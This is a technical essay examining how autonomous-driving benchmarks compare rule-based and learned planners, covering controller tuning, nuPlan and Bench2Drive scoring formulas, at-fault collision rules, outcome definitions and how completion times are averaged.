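With SMART traffic, PDM-Closed scored 62, 54 and 46 as density rose, the IDM planner scored 59, 58 and 53, and the learned planner PlanCNN scored 56, 12 and 0. PlanCNN had scored 61 in the densest traffic when the other cars used IDM, so changing the traffic model alone lowered its score to 0. The same change lowered the score of CaRL, the best planner on the ordinary tests, from 66 to 29, which Hagedorn and colleagues link to its training with IDM traffic.

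The results are less consistent than the paper's summary of them. As density increased, CaRL's score with SMART traffic fell steadily (69, 49 and 29), while PlanTF's score rose (34, 37 and 42). Each density had ten scenes, so a single scene can change a score by up to 10 points.

The rule-based planners also fail gracefully, by declining the lane change and staying in their lane. They keep much of their score because the car is still driving safely, even if it is on the wrong road. The equivalent at an unprotected turn is to keep waiting at the line, which a benchmark with a time limit would record as a timeout.

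## Choosing and tuning the rule-based controller

An engineer chooses the parameters that determine how long a rule-based controller waits at the line. In published comparisons, that engineer often belongs to the team proposing the learned policy and has little reason to spend weeks improving the controller. A weak controller is easy to build by accident and makes almost any learned policy look good.

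### Two rules that failed in opposite directions

Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, had the ego car turn left through a crowd in CARLA. Each episode began with five to thirty pedestrians walking around the intersection, five more joined every ten seconds, and the car had 45 seconds to get through. The rule-based baseline was CARLA's built-in driving agent, which mainly uses time to collision (TTC) to decide when to cross. It hit a pedestrian in 62% of 200 episodes at the intersection where the learned policies were trained, and in 64% at an intersection they had not been trained on.

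The rule never timed out. It took an average of 17.6 seconds to cross the first intersection, compared with 28.1 for Mokhtari and Wagner's best policy, so it had plenty of time to be more careful. A higher threshold would probably have prevented some of the crashes, but they describe no attempt to adjust the rule. They conclude that the rule-based method is not a viable solution, but their result shows this only for one ready-made agent, apparently with its original settings.

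The best learned policy included a separate hand-written check that projected the car and every pedestrian half a second ahead and applied full braking if the car would come within 0.5 m of a pedestrian. Adding this check to the plain learned policy cut collisions at the first intersection from 6% to zero and raised timeouts from 10% to 12%. The paper does not report results for CARLA's agent with the same check.

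Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, compared their learned policy with a rule that failed because it was too cautious. The rule chooses between driving at 5 m/s, driving at 1 m/s and stopping, and takes the fastest option that would still be safe 2 seconds later. The ego car counts as safe from another vehicle if it can still stop before the stop line, or if it can clear the area where their paths cross at least 3 seconds before the other vehicle gets there. Where the view of a lane ends, the rule assumes that a car is coming from that point at the speed limit.

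With a sensor range of 40 m, stopping was the only option the rule classed as safe. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the ego car stands 5 m from the middle of a 6 m crossing area and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the rate used in the paper. It clears the area after 8 m, which takes 3.3 seconds. If the speed limit is 10 m/s and the sensors reach 70 m, an imagined car at the edge of sensor range needs 6.7 seconds to reach the area. The margin is 3.4 seconds, so the ego car may go. With a range of 40 m, the imagined car needs only 3.7 seconds, leaving a margin of 0.4 seconds, so the ego car stays at the line forever, even if the road is empty.

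The learned policy got through the intersection at every sensor range. Its reward used the same two safety conditions as the rule, but the penalty was graded, from full at margins under 0.1 seconds to zero at 3 seconds. The policy also earned a smaller reward for speed, so it could accept a shorter margin when waiting would have reduced its reward more. It received the last five snapshots of the traffic, while the rule used only the current one. An engineer could have made the rule similarly flexible by shortening its margin at short sensor ranges, but the comparison includes only the 3-second version.

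A reader would conclude from one of these baselines that rule-based driving is reckless, and from the other that it is timid. In the 2018 Honda study, the team tuned the rule until it had no collisions, which makes it one of the timid ones.

### PDM-Closed, step by step

On nuPlan, the usual rule-based opponent is PDM-Closed. At the start of a run, it searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line as its path. It then repeats the same routine throughout the run:

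1. **Forecast.** Assume that every other road user keeps its present speed and direction for 8 seconds.
2. **Propose.** Use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to generate 15 trajectories, each 4 seconds long. They combine target speeds of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit with three positions: on the centre line, 1 m to its left and 1 m to its right.
3. **Simulate.** Run each proposal through a copy of nuPlan's steering controller and vehicle model, to get the movement that the car would really make.
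4. **Score.** Rate each simulated movement for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules.
5. **Pick.** Drive the proposal with the highest score, or brake if even that one would soon lead to a collision.

PDM-Closed has no separate gap rule for an unprotected turn. If the oncoming car will reach the crossing point at the same time as the faster proposals, those proposals score badly and the planner picks a slower one.

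The 15 proposals remove the need to fix one target speed for the IDM in advance. Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. The planner can instead choose among five speeds at every step. In reactive traffic on the Val14 test set, PDM-Closed scored 92 and the plain IDM planner scored 77. PDM-Closed's score fell to 89 without the sideways shifts, 88 without the range of speeds, and 86 without the forecasts.

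### Scoring with a near copy of the benchmark's formula

Dauner and colleagues write that the scoring function in step 4 closely resembles nuPlan's evaluation metrics. This matters because nuPlan's formula specifies exactly how to trade off goals that drivers balance intuitively.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the nuPlan score. nuPlan first takes a weighted average of four marks for each run: progress (weight 5), time to collision (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies this average by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and making too little progress. Most of the serious offences reduce the whole score to zero.

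Suppose a planner at a left turn can go now, which gives full progress but breaks the TTC limit, or wait and cover only 40% of the distance. Both options get full marks on the other measures. Going now scores (5 + 0 + 4 + 2)/16, or 69 out of 100. Waiting scores (2 + 5 + 4 + 2)/16, or 81. Breaking the TTC limit loses as many points as getting no credit for progress, so under this formula waiting scores higher as long as the car avoids the separate penalty for making too little progress.

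PDM-Closed makes decisions using nearly the same trade-offs as the benchmark's scoring. A planner trained on human driving, or one whose engineer chose sensible weights without consulting the benchmark, will sometimes make a different but equally reasonable choice and lose points for it.

Jaeger and colleagues show roughly how much such a match can raise a score. The standard reward for CaRL, their reinforcement-learning policy, is based on how much of the route the car completes. With that reward, CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic (log replay) and 90.6 in reactive traffic (IDM cars), compared with 92.8 and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. They then trained a second version, "nuPlan tuned", with a reward that copied the metric's weights and on a billion samples, twice as many as before. It scored 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic.

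Little of that gain came from avoiding crashes. In non-reactive traffic, the collision score was 97.4 before the change and 97.2 after it, still below PDM-Closed's 98.1. The comfort score rose from 89.1 to 97.1, and the scores for progress and for staying on the road also improved. The amount of training changed too, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend the tuned reward for general use. In early experiments, it made their policy worse in CARLA. A car that never moves gets perfect scores for speed, comfort and time to collision (TTC), so the policy can get stuck in that behavior during training.

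The formula also does not count running a red light or a stop sign, so neither version of CaRL received a penalty for these offences in its nuPlan training. A nuPlan score is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a planner handles intersections.

### The nuPlan record from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, rule-based planners were clearly ahead of purely learned ones. The best purely learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested, PlanCNN, scored 73 in non-reactive traffic and 72 in reactive traffic. Even the plain IDM planner, which is rule-based, scored higher in both.

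An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned part to PDM-Closed, won that year's nuPlan challenge, which had 25 teams. The learned part changes only the planned positions more than 2 seconds ahead, and nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds. The hybrid therefore drives exactly like PDM-Closed, and the learned part improves only the open-loop score, which also counted in the challenge. Letting the learned part correct the whole plan lowered the closed-loop score from 92 to 58.

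| Planner | Kind | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | Rule-based | 75.6 | 77.3 | 56.2 | 62.3 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (2025) | Learned, imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement (2025) | Hybrid | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
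| CaRL, standard (2025) | Learned, reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| CaRL, nuPlan tuned (2025) | Learned, reinforcement | 93.9 | 93.1 | – | – |
| Mosaic (2026) | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | – |
| DriveRL (2026) | Learned, reinforcement | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

The two CaRL rows are easy to confuse. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, lists CaRL at 93.87 and 93.12 without mentioning that these are the tuned version's scores. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, lists it at 91.3 and 90.6. Both pairs are correct, but a reader who saw only Look's would conclude that PDM-Closed was still ahead of reinforcement learning in 2025.

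DriveRL, the last row, is the "teacher" in Xiaomi's system. It learns to drive by reinforcement learning from the exact positions of other road users, and a second model then learns from it to drive using camera images. The team trained DriveRL on 922,703 recorded scenes, using 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. It is ahead of PDM-Closed in every column, and its collision scores on Val14 are also slightly better (98.8 against 98.1 in non-reactive traffic, a difference of about seven scenes out of 1,118).

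DriveRL trained on the same two kinds of traffic used in the test, with log replay in half of its training scenes and IDM cars in the other half. Earlier results with CaRL and self-play policies suggest that some of its lead could disappear in other traffic. Its training scenes also came from nuPlan's "trainval" split, a name that normally covers both training and validation recordings. Val14 consists of validation scenes, so if the team did not remove them, DriveRL trained on some of the scenes it was tested on. This overlap would not explain its much larger lead on Test14-hard, which is a separate set.

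DriveRL's lead over PDM-Closed on Test14-hard (25 points in non-reactive traffic and 14 in reactive traffic) is inflated because the set collects PDM-Closed's worst scenes, which favors any planner with different weaknesses. Look tested a simple rule-based planner that follows the route and samples smooth trajectories around it. On Val14 it scored 90.0 in non-reactive traffic and 90.4 in reactive traffic, below PDM-Closed, but on Test14-hard it scored 75.3 and 79.3, above PDM-Closed. DriveRL's lead of 10 to 15 points over this simple planner is probably a better measure of its advantage over written rules on Test14-hard.

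Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, argue that many of the hard scenes are hard only because of PDM-Closed's design. PDM-Closed fixes its path at the start, cannot change lanes, and penalizes rule violations so strictly that it cannot swerve around an obstacle. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches for a path again at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and relaxes some rules when something blocks the way. They report that RAD is the best rule-based planner on Test14-hard and on interPlan. RAD is also partly learned, since it chooses among typical manoeuvres extracted from human driving data.

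Hybrid planners have stayed near the top throughout. In *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, a learned planner with rule-based post-processing, each propose a trajectory at every step. *Mosaic* rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds, then uses a scoring formula modelled on nuPlan's to pick the better of those that remain. If both are rejected, the car brakes. Each planner alone had 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination had 16. On interPlan, the combination scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive* and 41.2 for PDM-Closed.

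Part of that improvement came from better rules. In PDM-Closed, the emergency brake works only below 5 m/s and slows the car at 4.05 m/s², which is nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking. Le Large and colleagues removed the speed condition and raised the braking to 8 m/s². Until then, learned planners had been compared with a controller that braked gently in an emergency.

### Sixteen textbook planners on the same perception

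Most nuPlan comparisons give every planner a perfect map and the exact position of everything around the car. Real cars rely on imperfect perception, and Look tested whether rule-based planners still perform well with it.

The learned policy was UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model that turns camera images into a driving plan. It detects and tracks other road users, predicts their movements, maps the road, and then uses a learned planner to choose a trajectory. Look froze the perception stages and replaced only the planner. The replacement planners received UniAD's detections, forecasts and road maps, including their errors, and no external map.

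Each replacement combines a method for finding a path with a method for choosing the car's motion along it. The four path methods are:

- **Reference line.** Follow the predicted road in the direction of the navigation command and ignore obstacles.
- **A\*.** Search a grid of half-metre cells for the cheapest route around obstacles.
- **Hybrid A\*.** Search in the same way, but only along arcs that a car can steer.
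- **RRT\*.** Grow a tree of random points toward the goal and keep the best branch.

The four motion methods are:

- **Lattice.** Generate many smooth trajectories around the path and take the cheapest one without a collision.
- **Optimization.** Adjust the steering and acceleration over the next 3 seconds to minimize a cost, starting from several different guesses.
- **s–t search.** Keep to the path and choose only how far along it the car should be at each moment.
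- **Dynamic window.** Consider the speeds and turning rates that the car can reach within half a second and pick the best one that leaves room to stop.

The s–t search is the method most similar to a gap rule. Suppose a crossing car will occupy the stretch between 12 and 16 m along the ego car's path from second 3 to second 4. The ego car must either be past 16 m by second 3, which requires an average speed of at least 5.3 m/s, or stay short of 12 m until second 4. The search compares the costs of these two options.

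Look ran the planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real drives as photorealistic scenes and adds cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the ego car. HUGSIM has 436 scenarios. The score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0.

| Path method | Lattice | Optimization | s–t search | Dynamic window |
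|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | **41.8** | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat UniAD's planner and seven did worse. The best and worst textbook planners differed by 15.6 points. Learning would have clearly won if the only textbook planner tested had been A* with s–t search, and clearly lost if it had been hybrid A* with optimization.

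The gains of the best planner depended on what the other car was doing:

| Added car | Hybrid A* with optimization | UniAD's planner | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 | 8.0 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 4.2 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Steers at the ego car | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
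| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

Scenarios with crossing cars are the closest match to an intersection, but they provide the weakest evidence. The gain of 15.1 points is large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31. The standard error is about twice as large as for oncoming cars, which suggests that HUGSIM has few crossing scenarios. In turns, the best textbook planner also left the route more often than UniAD's planner, because UniAD's road map often missed the branch that the car was supposed to take.

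The textbook planner gave no improvement against cars that steer at the ego car. It relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not predict the swerve, so it could not avoid the other car. In the scenarios where the textbook planner lost the most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived.

Both planners used the same perception, so Look could separate some of UniAD's planning mistakes from its perception mistakes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these, so the information needed to avoid the crash was available. Both planners hit a car in another 131, and the cause could be either planning or perception.

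Caution explains at most part of the textbook planner's gain. The planner did start more slowly, driving at 2.2 m/s after one second compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner. But its gain was smallest (4.0 points) in the scenarios where it drove much more slowly than UniAD's planner, and largest (14.6 points) where the two drove at similar speeds.

HUGSIM's scoring also helped because it does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, so a planner can go around a standing car without losing points. nuPlan does penalize it, and there hybrid A* with optimization scored 81.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, compared with 90.0 for the simple route-following lattice. Look attributes the gap to searched paths that cut corners through the oncoming lane. Cutting the corner on a left turn would put the car in front of drivers waiting to leave the side street.

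There is also a stronger learned opponent than UniAD's planner. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, three points above the best textbook planner. But it uses its own perception, so the comparison does not show whether its higher score comes from its planner or its perception.

### What a fair match requires

A fair comparison gives the learned policy and the rule-based controller the same information. In CARLA, Jaeger and colleagues compared the learned policy CaRL with PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the type and settings of each upcoming scripted scenario from the benchmark and applies rules written for that scenario. PDM-Lite had a driving score of 73 and CaRL 64. No real car could get this information, and the team suggests using PDM-Lite to produce training data instead of treating it as a competitor. Look's experiment comes much closer to giving both sides the same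 information, although UniAD's planner reads the internal signals of the perception stages, while the textbook planners read only their final outputs.

Both sides also need serious tuning toward the same goal. Giving them equal computing time would make little sense, because a rule with one threshold may reach its best after a few hundred runs, while DriveRL needs 96 processors for most of a day. Look tuned each textbook planner's weights and safety margins by random search, using 84 nuPlan training scenes for nuPlan and 120 training scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, for the open-loop test. He then used the nuScenes settings in HUGSIM unchanged. The s–t search's settings had worked for predicting what a human driver would do next, but in HUGSIM, where every run starts at 1 m/s, it barely accelerated, so its low scores there may reflect its settings more than the method.

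Tuning and testing have to use different episodes. A threshold with a true collision rate of 1% has a 13% chance of getting through 200 episodes without a crash. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same 200 episodes and keeps the lowest one without a crash can easily pick one that was lucky and will crash in new episodes. Learned policies can benefit from luck in the same way. For its self-play experiments, *DriveZero* reports the best checkpoint (saved version of the network) of each training run. If the team chose it by its test scores, those scores are somewhat too high.

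A comparison needs more than one rule-based controller, and the one that will represent them should be chosen before the test. Look's headline gain of 9.7 points comes from the planner that scored best of sixteen on the test itself. Luck can explain only part of that gain. If all sixteen were equally good, with a standard error of about 1.5 points each, the best would still be expected to score about 2.6 points above their average by chance. Anyone who had chosen a planner beforehand from its results on nuScenes or nuPlan would have picked the reference line with the lattice, the best of the sixteen on both. Its gain over UniAD's planner in HUGSIM was 2.8 points, about twice its standard error.

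## Deciding whether a run succeeded, crashed or timed out

After a controller drives an episode, software labels the run a success, a collision or a timeout. Benchmarks use different rules for this, so the same driving can pass in one benchmark and fail in another.

### Checking one run, step by step

A typical scoring routine repeats these checks at every time step:

1. Move the ego car and all other road users forward by one step.
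2. Check whether the ego car overlaps another road user or an obstacle.
3. Check whether it has left the road.
4. Check whether it has reached the goal.
5. Check whether the time limit has passed.

The first positive check ends the run and determines its label. The order of the checks matters only when two events occur in the same step. If another car hits the ego car just as it reaches the goal, this routine records a collision, while a routine that checks the goal first records a success. Such ties are rare, but even one could noticeably change the collision rate of a network that crashes only four times in 10,000 runs.

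A collision check can miss contacts in two ways. The simulator AETHER moves traffic in steps of 0.25 seconds, and a brief contact at a corner can begin and end between two steps. Its developers, Li and colleagues, therefore test the whole area that each car sweeps during a step. A check may also miss a second contact. The one in Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of an open-source toolkit for testing driving software, stops at the first collision it finds. It labels the collision front, side or rear according to which edge of the ego car overlaps most with the other vehicle.

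Benchmarks also differ in what happens after a crash. In the 2018 Honda study, a collision ended the run. BehaviorBench ends the run at any contact with another road user, whoever caused it. On nuPlan, the simulation continues, but the scorer leaves the struck road user out of all later measurements, according to the *nuplan-devkit* documentation from Motional, the company that developed the benchmark. Bench2Drive applies a penalty for each collision and lets the car continue, so a car can crash early in a run and still complete its route.

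In BehaviorBench, the ego car counts as reaching the goal only if it comes within 2 m of it while travelling below a set speed.

### Making the outcomes add up

The 2018 study reported success and collision rates but not timeout rates. Every run ends in one of these three ways, so its timeout rates in the Challenge scenario (60.80% for the rule and 0.70% for the time-to-go network) are 100% minus the success and collision rates.

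The subtraction works there because a run could end in only three ways. When runs can end in more ways, the remainder combines several outcomes. In IDM traffic on BehaviorBench's random scenes, PDM-Closed reached its goal in 67.7% of runs and caused a collision in 1.2%. The remaining 31.1% includes timeouts, road departures and collisions that the ego car did not cause, and readers cannot calculate the share of each from the two published rates.

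*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) describes a system trained to coordinate several cars at once. It defines the collision rate as 100% minus the success rate, but it also counts a run that reaches the 50-step limit as a failure, so timeouts are counted as collisions. The two comparison methods succeeded in 65 and 69 of 100 test runs, and the paper reports exactly 35 and 31 collisions. Either no run timed out or some of those collisions were cars that never got across. This ambiguity matters for the paper's main claim, because a method that waits too long and a method that crashes need different fixes.

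The outcomes can also overlap. Under log replay, AETHER's at-fault and not-at-fault collision counts add up to 42% to 50% of runs, depending on the planner, while Li and colleagues report that 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision. The totals probably differ because a run could continue after a crash that was not the ego car's fault, then have one that was, and be counted twice. Consistent with this, an example settings file in their supplement stops runs only for at-fault collisions.

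Some runs produce no result. Four of AETHER's replay runs with the planner TransFuser failed for technical reasons, and the comparison leaves them out, using 161 pairs of runs for TransFuser and 165 for each of the other planners. Four runs make little difference here, but in a table with a few dozen runs per category, dropping them or counting them as failures can change the ranking.

### One run under four definitions of success

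In the 2018 study, a run succeeded if the ego car reached the goal within the time limit without a collision. Lifshits and colleagues count a run as a success only if every vehicle crosses, which gets harder as vehicles are added. If each of five cars gets across in 98% of runs, independently of the others, all five get across in about 90% of runs.

To succeed on Bench2Drive, the car must finish its route in the allotted time without breaking a traffic rule. *SimLingo* (2025), a paper on a planner that drives from camera images, specifies one exception, which is that driving below the minimum speed does not make a run fail.

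BehaviorBench gives each run a score rather than labelling it a success or failure. The score multiplies three pass-or-fail factors (no at-fault collision, no road departure, goal reached) by a mark for driving quality. Distelzweig and colleagues weight that mark 50% for alignment with the lane, 30% for keeping to its centre and 20% for comfort.

Suppose the ego car has to turn left at a traffic light with no green arrow. It waits for a gap, crosses the stop line just after the light has turned red, and reaches its goal after 18 seconds without a collision. The car behind it stops at the red light and is still there when the run ends. The ego car's driving scores 0.9 for comfort, 0.8 for alignment and 0.7 for centring.

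| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | Success | Goal reached within 20 seconds, no collision |
| All vehicles across | Failure | The car behind has not crossed |
| Bench2Drive success rate | Failure | The ego car ran a red light |
| BehaviorBench score | 79 out of 100 | All three factors are 1, and 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.21 = 0.79 |

BehaviorBench has no traffic lights, so it cannot penalize running a red light. If the gap in traffic had come three seconds later, the run would have counted as a timeout in the 2018 study but would still have been the same failure on Bench2Drive. None of these definitions is unreasonable, but a 90% success rate under one is not comparable to an 80% rate under another.

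### Who caused the crash

Suppose the recorded driver in a log-replay test crossed at a steady speed with another car 10 m behind. If the ego car drives 2 m/s slower than that driver did, the car behind hits it after 5 seconds. If it stops to wait where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind hits it sooner. A real driver in the car behind would have braked in both cases.

Many benchmarks separate at-fault collisions from the rest. Motional describes them as collisions that a properly performing planner should have prevented. The rules for identifying them use only information from the moment of contact: which cars were moving, which sides touched, and where the ego car was in its lane.

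All the benchmarks here count a crash as the ego car's fault if it drives into a stopped vehicle, and none do if another car runs into the back of it while it is waiting. They differ on the typical crash in a badly judged left turn, in which an oncoming car hits the side of the ego car while it is crossing the oncoming lane. The table assumes the ego car is still moving and is entirely within its own turning lane.

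| Rule | At fault? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, as described by Motional | No | A side collision counts only if the car is not fully inside one lane |
| nuPlan, as described by Dauner and colleagues | Yes | A side collision counts if the car is in an intersection |
| BehaviorBench | No | A side collision counts only during a lane change |
| AETHER | Yes | The ego car is at fault unless it is stationary or a faster car hits it from behind |

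The first two rows describe the same benchmark. Dauner and colleagues built the planner that won its 2023 challenge, so their account deserves weight, but it contradicts Motional's official text on the crash that matters most at an unprotected turn. If the software follows Motional's text, a planner that crashes this way loses only its marks for time to collision and can still score 69 out of 100 with full marks for everything else.

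A few centimetres can also change which car is at fault. If the cars collide at the ego car's front bumper instead of its side, the ego car is at fault under every rule in the table.

In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues treat pedestrians and cyclists as a special case, always holding the ego car responsible for touching one. Because these road users only replay their recorded movements, a pedestrian can walk into an ego car that has stopped on the crosswalk. That contact counts against the controller, even if the car stopped there to let someone else pass.

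### Counting only at-fault collisions

The best evidence on how much fault rules matter comes from AETHER's paired runs. Runs with reactive traffic had 0.28 fewer not-at-fault collisions per run than those with log replay (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.38). The interval is wide because there were only 55 scenes, but it is well above zero.

It is unclear whether at-fault collisions are more common with reactive traffic than under replay. They occurred in 113 of 656 runs under replay and in 139 with reactive traffic, a rise of 0.04 per run with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Because this interval includes zero, it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that replay under-counts collisions caused by the ego car. The increase appeared for all four planners, so it may well be real. However, the other cars' reactions may not be the cause, because AETHER's reactive mode also adds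 vehicles when fewer than five are moving near the ego car, which gives it more to hit.

Without a fault rule, a replay test would mostly measure how closely a planner keeps to the recorded driver's schedule. Nearly all the collisions that Li and colleagues classed as not at fault were rear-end hits. The ego car was stationary in only 10% of the not-at-fault collisions, so it was usually moving, but more slowly than the human driver had. It had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the previous 2 seconds in just 6% of them, so it is hard to argue that sudden stops provoked these crashes. Counting them would penalise cautious controllers, including any gap rule that waits longer than the recorded driver did.

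However, excluding a crash assumes that the fault rule is right, and the left turn shows that it may not be. A controller that pulls out too early gets hit in the side, and two of the four rules above leave those crashes out of the at-fault rate, so the exclusion benefits reckless controllers as well as cautious ones.

Real drivers sometimes fail to brake, so a car that dawdles through an intersection raises the risk of a rear-end crash, even if an insurer would blame the driver behind. AETHER's reactive cars brake whenever something blocks their path, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this traffic matches real driving. Of the nine not-at-fault collisions that remained with reactive traffic, eight involved one planner, GaussianFusion. This could be chance, or it could reflect something odd in how GaussianFusion drives. A table of only at-fault collisions would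 not have shown the pattern.

The sensible compromise is to exclude not-at-fault collisions from the main rate under log replay, publish them in a separate column, and count every collision when the other cars can react. It also matters whether the run continues after a collision. BehaviorBench does not penalize a not-at-fault collision in the first factor of its score, but the collision ends the run before the car reaches its goal, which makes the third factor and the whole score zero. Its fault rule therefore affects the published collision rate but has almost no effect on the score.

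AETHER also examines whether the simulator caused the crash. The simulator reconstructs camera images from a recorded drive, and the images get worse as the ego car leaves the recorded path. Li and colleagues call a time step trusted if the car is within 2 or 3 m of that path, depending on the planner, and within 10 degrees of its heading. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in trusted steps. For the planner VAD, the figure was 51%, so poor images may have contributed to about half of its at-fault crashes.

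### What a single driving score hides

Bench2Drive's main number is the driving score, in which every offence multiplies the completed share of the route by a penalty. *SafeDrive* (2026), the paper on the planner of that name, lists the penalties:

| Offence | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting something else | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
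| Failing to get through a scenario within 4 minutes | 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.70 |

Different runs can get the same score. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes its route scores 50, and so does a car that drives half the route perfectly and then stops for good without a penalty. Continuing can also lower the score. A car that stops after a clean 80% of the route scores 80, while one that continues, hits a vehicle and finishes scores 60. *SimLingo* describes this trade-off for CARLA's long routes and reports that it does not occur on Bench2Drive's short ones. The formula still allows it there, but the problem would show up in the success rate, which counts both runs as failures.

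Bench2Drive's two scoring protocols differ on the last line of the table. Wang and colleagues explain in their study of open-loop and closed-loop scores that the CARLA v2 protocol multiplies the driving score by 0.70 for each minimum-speed offence. The Bench2Drive protocol leaves these offences out and allows more time for the route. It reports speed separately as "efficiency", which *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as the ego car's speed relative to nearby traffic, averaged over 20 checkpoints along the route.

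The choice of protocol can change whether a cautious car scores higher than one that crashes. Suppose one car waits at a busy turn until the scenario's 4-minute limit has passed, then completes its route. Another car pulls out at once, hits a vehicle and also completes its route. Under the Bench2Drive protocol, the waiting car scores 70 and the other 60. Under the CARLA v2 protocol, a single minimum-speed offence lowers the waiting car's score to 49, so the car that crashed scores higher.

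The same planners get noticeably different published scores under the two protocols:

| Planner | Driving score, CARLA v2 | Success rate, CARLA v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive | Success rate, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 9.54% | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| VAD | 39.42 | 10.00% | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 30.73% | 59.95 | 29.82% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 48.20% | 73.86 | 50.00% |

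Hydra-NeXt gains 8 points from the change of protocol, more than many papers claim for a new method. UniAD scores below VAD in one column and above it in the other, although this may be noise. Wang and colleagues collected the figures from different papers and estimate that the same model's score varies by about 5 points between runs.

They attribute SafeDrive's low closed-loop rank to points lost for driving too slowly, but the protocols also cast doubt on this explanation. They say its score comes from the Bench2Drive protocol, which doesn't lower the driving score for slow driving. The SafeDrive paper, however, includes the slow-driving penalty in its formula. Either SafeDrive was penalized for slow driving and its rivals were not, which makes the ranking unfair, or slow driving hurt its score only through timeouts.

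Under the Bench2Drive protocol, a successful route has full completion and no penalties, so it scores 100. Subtracting the success rate from the average driving score therefore gives the points that a planner earned on routes it failed. *Bench2Drive-Plan* reports almost the same driving score for TCP-traj (51.44) and BEV-RGB (51.10), but TCP-traj succeeded on 58 of the 220 routes and BEV-RGB on 47. BEV-RGB earned more partial credit, and about 30 of its 51 points came from routes on which it broke a rule, hit something or never arrived.

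## Completion time and its trade-off with collisions

Most driving studies average completion time over successful runs only, which excludes the slowest runs, those that reach the time limit. Robotics papers often do the same. *GaussFly* (2026), on flying drones around obstacles, averages the number of steps to the goal over successful episodes. *SoNIC* (2024), on robots moving through crowds, also averages time over successful episodes but averages path length over all episodes, including crashes and timeouts, so dividing its path length by its time does not give the robot's speed.

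### Counting the runs that never arrived

In the 2018 study's Challenge scenario, successful runs took 12.55 seconds on average with the time-to-collision rule and 7.94 seconds, or 37% less, with the time-to-go network. These averages are not directly comparable, because the rule's covers only the 39.2% of runs in which a long enough gap happened to open early.

The simplest remedy is to enter every failed run at the 20-second limit:

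- Rule: 0.392 × 12.55 + 0.608 × 20 = 17.1 seconds
- Network: 0.9846 × 7.94 + 0.0154 × 20 = 8.1 seconds

The network's lead grows from 4.6 seconds to 9, and it now takes less than half as long as the rule.

Statisticians call this kind of average a restricted mean. Each run contributes its own time or the limit, whichever is smaller. The restricted mean equals the area under a curve that shows the share of runs still unfinished at each moment up to the limit. If a study publishes this curve, readers can calculate the average for any shorter limit, so they can compare a test that stops at 20 seconds with one that stops at 13.

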